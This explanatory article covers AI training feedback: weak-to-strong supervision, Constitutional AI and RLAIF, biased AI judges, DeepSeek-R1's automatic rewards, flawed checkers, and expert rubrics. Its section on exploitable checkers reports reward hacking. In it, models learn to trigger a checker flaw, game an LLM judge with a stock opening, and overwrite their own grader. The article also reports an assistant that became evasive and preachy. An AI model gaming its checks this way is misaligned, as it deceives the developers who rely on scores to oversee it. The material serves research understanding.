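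GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Burns and colleagues think that the labels, like InstructGPT's feedback, only have to bring out what the model learned in pretraining. The teacher's mistakes can also be hard for a student to copy if they follow no pattern it recognises. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. But a student can copy mistakes that are systematic and easy to learn, such as the labelling of Shibas as "fox".

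Training for longer made this worse. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The copying decreased with a loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. Suppose the teacher's label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Ordinary training has a target of 0 for "yes", so the slope is 0.8 and pushes the student hard towards "no". If the student's own answer counts for three-quarters of the target and the label for one quarter, the target is 0.75 and the slope is only 0.05. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the new loss raised the typical share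 recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it could also make the student resist the teacher's label just as strongly when the label is right.

The results were much worse for predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT, the task closest to RLHF. There the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than their evaluators.

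Later work has improved the methods without removing that difficulty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text that differed from their training data. For two pairs of models, ordinary training recovered 11% and 30% of the gap, while a method that used three weak teachers recovered 75% and 86%. The gap was only about four points of accuracy for each pair, so the better method gained three or four points. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when teacher and student were close in size, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a far more capable model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that the main limits are the teacher's quality and training the student too closely on the teacher's labels.

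All of these experiments may be easier than the problem they represent. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the right behaviour was already easy to elicit. Pretraining text won't contain examples of people doing tasks that only a model can do. Human evaluators' mistakes may also be easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's mistakes, since language models are trained on so much text about how people think.

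## Constitutional AI and a model's judgements in place of people's

A language model can also judge answers in place of people. In this method, called AI feedback, the model picks the better of two answers, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and a model applied them to more than 180,000 pairs of answers.

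Anthropic had motives besides saving labour. Crowd workers had rewarded its earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Fixing this with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels. The 16 principles were also short enough for anyone to read, whereas nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of comparisons.

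### One request through both stages

The method starts with a model that RLHF has trained to be helpful and nothing else. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended an app called VeryEasyHack (which is fictitious). The first stage turns such answers into training examples:

1. A program adds an instruction to the conversation, asking the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
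2. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
3. The program repeats these steps until it has four rewrites, drawing one of the 16 principles at random each time.
4. A pretrained model learns from the original request paired with each rewrite, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The critiques aren't part of the examples, so the model learns to give the better answer straight away.

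In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi request. Suppose A is a one-line refusal, while B refuses and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model then completes the line "The answer is:", and its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" become the label.

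If those probabilities are 20% and 80%, the reward model's loss is

$$-0.8 \ln P - 0.2 \ln (1-P)$$

where *P* is the reward model's own probability that B is better. This loss is lowest when *P* is 0.8, which means that B scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above A. With a plain verdict for B, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. Bai and colleagues found that the graded labels worked much better.

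The researchers also tried letting the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It then assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap in log probability between the two answers at 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. The rest of the second stage is the same as in RLHF.

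### The labels that remained

| Training input | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers | 16 |
| Harmful requests | Crowd workers | 42,496 |
| Harmful requests | A model | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | Crowd workers | 135,296 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | A model | 182,831 |

The method therefore removed only the human labels for harmlessness. People still supplied every comparison for helpfulness, and the model that wrote the critiques had been trained on such comparisons too. The researchers also wrote a few example critiques, rewrites and comparisons for the models to follow.

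Crowd workers then talked to the finished models and chose between their replies. They judged the model trained on AI feedback significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI-feedback model was not much less helpful and was almost never evasive.

The test wasn't quite fair to the human labels. Anthropic had collected them under instructions that simply asked about harm, which favoured evasive answers, but it told the crowd workers in the test to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that avoided the subject. Labels from people following the new instructions might have done as well as the AI's. But the mismatch shows an advantage of AI feedback, because a developer who changes a principle can relabel every pair without hiring anyone.

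The critiques often contained false or exaggerated complaints. In an exchange about shoplifting, one critique included a warning that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned children. The rewrites were usually less harmful anyway, and large models did about as well when they skipped the critique.

Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant preachy. It reacted harshly to some requests and told other users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", whatever they had asked. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, and using a model as the judge doesn't prevent it. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and using many principles instead of one both seemed to help.

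### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one copy of a small model with people's choices and another with the choices of a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators then compared each copy's outputs with those of the model before RL.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
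|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the original model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the original model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless answers (original model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The differences in the first two rows aren't statistically significant, and in direct comparisons evaluators liked both versions equally. Both wrote longer summaries than the original model. Correcting for length lowered their win rates on summaries to 61% and 59%, still about equal to each other.

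The cost estimate used GPT-4's 2023 prices and left out the cost of training annotators. At the estimated rates, the 1.4 million comparisons used for Llama 2 would have cost about $950,000 if people made them and $85,000 if a model did.

Training with AI labels worked as well as training with human labels, even though the AI labels produced a less accurate reward model. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 74.2% of new human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Some of that difference may come from the second model learning the habits of particular annotators, which wouldn't necessarily make the summaries better. Lee and colleagues also report that the AI judge agreed with people on 78% of summaries, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. The AI judge had an easier test, though, because they kept only the pairs on which the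 human annotator felt confident.

A model can even improve by judging its own answers. In one experiment, a model rated its answers from 1 to 10, and evaluators preferred the version trained on those ratings to the original 66% of the time. Like Meta's annotators, the model could apparently recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

For simpler labels, AI's lower price can also improve results, because researchers can afford more labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from either source, classifiers trained on labels from the better of two AI annotators matched or slightly beat those trained on human labels. With 24,774 AI labels, which cost a tenth as much as the human set, three of the four classifiers did better than with human labels, and the fourth did worse.

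### Order, style and shared mistakes

Models used as judges have biases that aren't in the principles they are given. To test for position bias, Lee and colleagues showed models each pair of summaries twice, in opposite orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the summary in the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first position. The smallest model did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second.

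Averaging the results from both answer orders removes much of the judge's bias toward an answer's position. If a judge gives 70% to whichever answer comes first, answer A gets 70% in one order and 30% in the other, for an average of 50%. The price of six cents per label includes asking the judge twice.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward long answers or text that resembles its own, because each answer keeps its length and style in either position. Using a model as the judge is riskiest when it is the same as the model being trained or closely related to it, because the two are then likely to make some of the same mistakes, and the reward reinforces them.

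Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, tested judges from the student model's own family and from others. The reward is how probable each word of the student's answer is according to the judge, rather than a verdict on the answer. With a 500-million-parameter Qwen model as both student and judge, the trained version beat the original in 63% of comparisons. With a larger judge from Google's Gemma family, it won 70%. Size doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since a Qwen judge three times as large did no better than the small one. A judge with random parameters still produced a win rate of 55.8%, so a few points of these gains don't come from judgement.

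This reward favours the judge's own style by design, and Gorbett and Shirazi warn that long training could make the student imitate it. They didn't see this happen, but their runs were short, their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and other AI models graded the results.

### Giving people the hard cases

If a model labels easy pairs well, people can concentrate on the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the pairs that people should label. A model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

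A gap of +2 means the reward model gives the label an 88% chance of being right, while a gap of −2 means only a 12% chance, even though the model trained on that label. A label with such a negative gap conflicts with the pattern in the others and is probably a mistake. The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, sends people the doubtful pairs just above them, and keeps the labels with the highest gaps. A new reward model then trains on the improved set, and the process repeats.

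This method matched the accuracy of full human labelling on Anthropic's comparisons and a set of Reddit summaries, with 6–7% of the human work. Models fine-tuned on the resulting data did better than models fine-tuned on human labels alone.

Like confident learning, this method can miss mistakes that the model has learned. If the AI judge consistently favours long answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and those labels end up at the top of the list, where people check very few of them. The program might also reverse the few labels that correctly favoured a short answer. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data. That should expose a judge that has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a moderate bias.

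Some ways of using people's time are also more effective than others. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used a small amount of expert input on difficult cases to help a language model revise its codebook, the written instructions for labelling. The revised codebook worked better than one that experts developed by hand. But having experts edit or approve the instructions directly didn't seem to be the best use of their time.

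### Correcting a biased judge

More labels from a biased judge don't reduce its bias. Suppose that people choose the longer of two equally good summaries 50% of the time, while an AI judge chooses it 70% of the time. With 10,000 AI labels, the estimated preference for the longer summary is about 70%. A million AI labels would give about the same estimate with a smaller margin of error. Adding 500 human labels to the 10,000 AI labels only lowers the estimate to about 69%.

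Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The AI judge also labels the 500 pairs that people have labelled. It chooses the longer summary 70% of the time there and people choose it 50% of the time, so the judge is 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from the estimate for the 10,000 pairs gives the right answer, 50%. In training, the same subtraction applies to the loss:

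$$\text{corrected loss} = L_{\text{AI}} - (L'_{\text{AI}} - L'_{\text{human}})$$

Here *L*<sub>AI</sub> is the average loss on the large set. The two terms in brackets are the average losses on the small set, first with the AI's labels and then with people's.

The AI labels are still useful because they make the estimate more precise. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the judge disagreed with people on 5% of pairs, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 1.1 points, which would otherwise take about 2,000 human labels. The judge in the example disagrees on at least 20% of pairs, so the standard error would be at least 1.8 points. A judge that agrees with people more often therefore reduces the number of human labels needed, but adding more AI labels soon stops improving the estimate.

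The small set has to represent the pairs the developer cares about, so it can't consist only of hard cases. If it comes from an older dataset whose answers another model wrote, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current model is more likely to write than the older model was. If the current model is 1.5 times as likely to write each of the two answers, the pair gets a weight of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

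To test the correction, Xia and colleagues deliberately biased three AI judges, which then agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table shows win rates after fine-tuning with Rafailov and colleagues' method.

| Task and bias of the judge | Labels simply mixed | With correction | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
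| Positive film reviews, order | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, judge's own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap. On summaries, it still added 2.4 points when only 5% of the pairs had target labels. The gain on dialogue is less certain, because each of those figures has a margin of error of 1.9 points.

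In these experiments, models supplied the target labels in place of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model labelled film reviews. The results therefore show that the method can move a model towards one judge's preferences using mostly labels from another. With human annotators, the method would reproduce whatever they preferred, including any liking for flattery.

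### Learning from annotators' reasons

A person who compares two answers usually knows why one is better, but a comparison records only the winner. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains judges on the reasons as well. Better judges are useful for more than preference labels. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers also use LLM judges to evaluate models and to score answers against rubrics where no automatic check exists.

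The usual way to train a judge is to have it write out its reasoning and a verdict, then reward it if the verdict matches the human label. This works well for maths, where correctness is obviously the main criterion. When judging a chat answer, a judge may apply its criteria carefully and still be wrong because it chose the wrong ones. It also can't learn from a single reward which part of its reasoning failed.

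The new method uses one model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the request and the two answers, while the teacher's also includes the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason. As the student writes its judgement, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each next word, and the student learns to match them. In one example, an annotator wrote that an explanation of some code "correctly includes" certain details. At the point where the student named its first criterion, the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 97%, while the student's probability was split among several options.

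The names of criteria made up 0.4% of the words in a sample of judgements but accounted for 11% of the difference between teacher and student. So the reasons did affect the choice of criteria, on which a verdict gives the least guidance.

In other places, the reason made the teacher less certain. When judging a story, one student gave "Originality" an 83% probability as its criterion. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over "Correctness", "Fidelity" and other alternatives. Hong and colleagues got the best results by training only on the 30% of positions where the reason reduced the teacher's uncertainty least or increased it. They think this teaches the idea behind a criterion rather than a particular word for it.

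With a 30-billion-parameter model, training the judge on reasons rather than verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat answers and from 71.8% to 79.2% on factuality. Training on verdicts alone worked as well or better for maths. The judges also chose the best of eight pieces of creative writing. As decided by another AI model, picks by the judge trained on reasons beat a set of reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained on verdicts. The team didn't use the judges to train a chatbot.

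Annotators have to think of a reason in order to choose, so writing it down adds little work. But the method depends on reasons that name a criterion. A reason such as "this answer is better overall" gives the teacher almost nothing to pass on.

### Who chooses the principles

With AI feedback, people still decide what counts as a good answer. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles for research, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a larger group rewrite them. They also warned that developers who need fewer annotators may release systems whose behaviour few people have looked at.

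Lee and colleagues advise that labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a model's biased judgements could do serious harm.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that designers who choose the principles extend their own judgement to every comparison the model makes. It describes two variations that give other people more influence. Collective Constitutional AI draws the principles from a wider group. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model extract them from comparisons that people have already made, so it still needs human labels.

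## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. It can compare a model's solution to a maths problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on test inputs, so no person has to judge the result. Each of these automatic checks costs almost nothing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length from automatic checks alone, and R1, a more polished model that was also trained on data from people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained both.

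### Rewards for right answers

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Its prompt was a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. Two fixed rules scored each attempt. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer, or if the code passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. The format reward was for using the markers and had equal weight. Nobody wrote an example of good reasoning, and neither rule checked whether the reasoning made sense.

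DeepSeek deliberately left out demonstrations. Its researchers argue that people's written solutions often omit the reflection and checking that went into them, and that imitating people would keep a model from finding other methods. They also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

On AIME 2024, a maths competition for US high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution the model broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the start. No rule directly rewarded this behaviour, but presumably the model reached the right answer more often when it caught its own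 mistakes.

However, the model learned mathematics from its pretraining text, not from yes-or-no rewards. That text included a great deal of maths and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks the base model could already produce plausible solutions and RL picked out the good ones. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation for its results, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese competition held after the pretraining data ended.

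People could hardly have supplied this feedback. The run scored 5.3 million attempts in about 198 hours, or seven to eight per second. Even if a person could judge each attempt in one minute, which is fast for a solution thousands of words long, about 450 people would have had to work around the clock. The computing cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the pretraining of the base model.

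DeepSeek chose problems based on what a program could check. It excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also did little RL on software engineering because the tests took so long to run that they held up training.

### Scoring attempts against each other

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scored them against one another. Each attempt's score, called its advantage, is

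$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The advantage then multiplies the push towards that attempt, as the reward did in the dog example.

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. (This leaves out the format reward.)

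| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Each attempt with the rarer outcome has a larger effect on the model. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard questions, since a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. A developer therefore needs questions that the current model gets right only some of the time.

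### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards did not cover.

To make R1 readable, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on the rewritten solutions before any RL. It says it chose this style mostly because users like reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud, and it warns that the style may create unwarranted trust.

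After a round of RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were the model's own correct solutions to reasoning problems. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and included demonstrations reused from an earlier model. For tasks without a reliable automatic check, DeepSeek relied on people to create the training examples. But DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons for helpfulness, judging 66,000 pairs of answers four times each.

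| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the rewritten solutions | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese competition, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Chat answers, judged by GPT-4 (ArenaHard) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The additions made R1 far better at following instructions and at chat but barely improved its mathematics. R1 scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition.

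The last stage of RL combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When it trained with the helpfulness model for longer, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming. This is the same overoptimisation seen in RLHF.

### Finding the mistake in a long attempt

If a solution is right for twenty lines and goes wrong in the twenty-first, training with a single reward at the end makes all twenty-one lines less likely.

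In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this by having people label individual steps of model-written maths solutions. They published about 800,000 of these labels as a dataset called PRM800K. A process reward model learns from such labels to score each step of a new solution. The labels are expensive and hard to get right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

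In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a process reward model to find the first error in each of 3,000 failed attempts at maths problems. In 88% of them, at least one step came before the error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. Their method gives a partial reward to that opening and none to what follows.

They also prove a theorem about how much this can help. In their model, a problem takes *H* steps with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices leads to the right answer. The policy starts by choosing at random. If it gets a reward only at the end, the number of attempts it needs grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*H*</sup>/*H*. If something locates the first error in each failed attempt, the number grows roughly in proportion to *H*.

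If a random policy has a one-in-two chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 attempts, and it learns nothing from a reward at the end until it first succeeds. If feedback shows where each attempt went wrong, the policy learns the first step from the half of attempts that get it right. Half of the attempts then get the second step right as well, and the policy learns the remaining steps the same way.

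The theorem assumes that feedback always locates the first error exactly and that each problem has only one route to the answer, though real problems usually have more. Most importantly, it assumes that the model chooses at random, which a pretrained model doesn't do. A model that gets each of the 20 steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem in 12% of attempts, so rewarding only the final answer works well enough. The exponential advantage applies to problems on which the model's choices are close to random.

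The method's gain over ordinary GRPO was modest, averaging 1.4 to 1.9 points across eight maths benchmarks for three Qwen models. In a separate test, its process reward model located the first error exactly in 63% of failed solutions and placed it too late in 7%, which would lead the method to reward a mistake. Two earlier ways of using step-by-step feedback did worse than GRPO on both of the models not yet trained to follow instructions. The policy also learned to increase its reward by splitting its work into many tiny steps, which put more of the text before the first error. Liu and colleagues prevented this by no longer rewarding the last stretch before the error.

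### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

People write the reference answers and tests behind most automatic checks, and both can be wrong. Even comparing two numbers can go wrong, because a simple program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

A model can earn rewards on multiple-choice questions by guessing. *DeepSeek-R1*'s training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, so a blind guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the full reward. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that rewarding lucky guesses reinforces the faulty reasoning that preceded them.

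For code, a widely repeated figure is that 59.4% of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had serious flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the model. Three engineers had vetted each task before the benchmark came out in 2024.

The figure comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, not at random, and had at least six engineers review each. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark, and didn't examine the 362 tasks outside this group. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding tests that are too strict, but it would mostly miss tests that are too lenient,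 since a model tends to pass those.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one bug report was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentioned. A correct fix that used a different function name would therefore fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

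If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter recalled from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. This audit did look for lenient tests, and engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks the main problem was that an incomplete fix could pass. The highest pass rate was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

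Both benchmarks measure models, but developers build training tasks in the same way. DeepSeek's tasks included about 8,000 bug fixes from public projects, each with its own unit tests. During training, a test that is too strict discourages good code, and one that is too lenient rewards bad code.

### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

How much harm these errors do depends mostly on whether the model can bring them about. As with the dog photographs, random mistakes weaken the signal without changing its direction. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The gap between them is

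$$1 - a - b$$

A model still learns from a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but the gap of 70 percentage points means it learns more slowly than with a perfect checker.

Some models can learn even when the gap is small. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving a gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, the gap is zero, and the model learned nothing. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, however, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

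An error that the model can trigger at will is far more dangerous. In another surveyed experiment, the checker for a set of arithmetic problems accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a sound checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

Automatic checks can have exploitable errors that nobody planted. When one policy was trained against a language-model judge, the judge approved responses containing little more than the opening "Thought Process:", and 94% of the policy's outputs came to take that form. Programs with fixed rules can also be exploited. In a programming experiment where the model could overwrite the file that graded it, the small model Phi-4-mini did so in 99.9% of attempts and legitimately solved 1.2% of the problems.

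A checker's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training, which limits the usual defence of using a more accurate checker. Training pushes the policy toward answers that exploit the checker's weaknesses, and a fixed set of test answers may not include any of these. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training.

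### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the same 500 maths problems rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The researchers also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards improved it little or not at all, and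 reversed rewards made it collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also found them in models outside the Qwen family. It links them to a side effect of the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change a word's probability. When rewards are random, this limit can make the outputs a model already tends to produce even more likely.

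The oddest result comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026), which trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, preceded by an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The random questions had no answers for the model to recall. Most likely, the model could already do the maths, and some training runs happened to make it do so more reliably.

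These experiments make it harder to tell what a model has learned from a reward. When a model's score rises on an old benchmark, especially if it is a Qwen model, the human answer key used to compute the reward may have contributed little to the gain. Researchers can check this by training a second copy of the model on random rewards and testing both copies on new problems.

### Proof checkers

DeepSeek left proofs out in 2025 because its programs couldn't judge them. A proof checker can judge a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, with every step spelled out. The checker accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a step that merely sounds convincing fails, and nobody has to read the proof to find out whether it holds.

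Formal proof is useful as a reward. In one method Gupta and Joshi describe, a model answers a question several times, and its most common answer earns a reward only if it can be proved in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with an answer key. But a program first had to translate each question and answer into Lean, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

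A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when formalizing it, the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a model could never earn a reward for proving it. If someone writes "greater than 2 and less than 2", no such *n* exists, and the checker accepts a trivial proof.

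Such slips are common. Gupta and Joshi also cover an audit of five collections of formal problems, which reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

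## Professionals paid to write tasks and grading criteria

No program can check whether a legal memo is sound or a treatment plan is safe, and the same is true of most professional work. Around the start of 2025, developers began to worry that training on people's ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable. Meanwhile, models trained on automatic checks kept getting better at programming. Developers responded by paying professionals to write checks for other kinds of work. They have spent billions of dollars on this, according to an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*.

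Most of these checks are rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, often with point values. An expert decides once what a good answer to a task must contain, and a language model then grades any number of attempts against the list. This is a form of AI feedback, but a rubric usually covers a single request, unlike Anthropic's 16 principles, which covered every request.

### From a lawyer's memo to a reward

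*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how experts design tasks, write the solutions they expect, specify what earns a reward, and sometimes grade attempts themselves. A lawyer might supply a contract and some emails, ask whether the client can get out of the deal, write the memo they hope to receive, and list 20 points a good memo covers. The model in training then writes perhaps 16 memos. A second model checks each one against the 20 points, and RL makes the higher-scoring memos more likely.

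Partial credit helps because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same reward. With a rubric, a memo that meets nine criteria scores higher than one that meets six, so the model can learn even when none of its memos is good enough to send.

Other tasks require software as well as a prompt. An RL environment is a simulated workplace or set of tools in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it must build a pivot table. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Some tasks have an exact answer that a program can check, and others need a rubric.

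The tasks must also be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the current model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, which a seller can check by having another expert try to solve it without seeing the answer. When the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may discard the task and move on to harder ones. Developers therefore have to keep buying new tasks as models improve.

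### Scoring a medical answer

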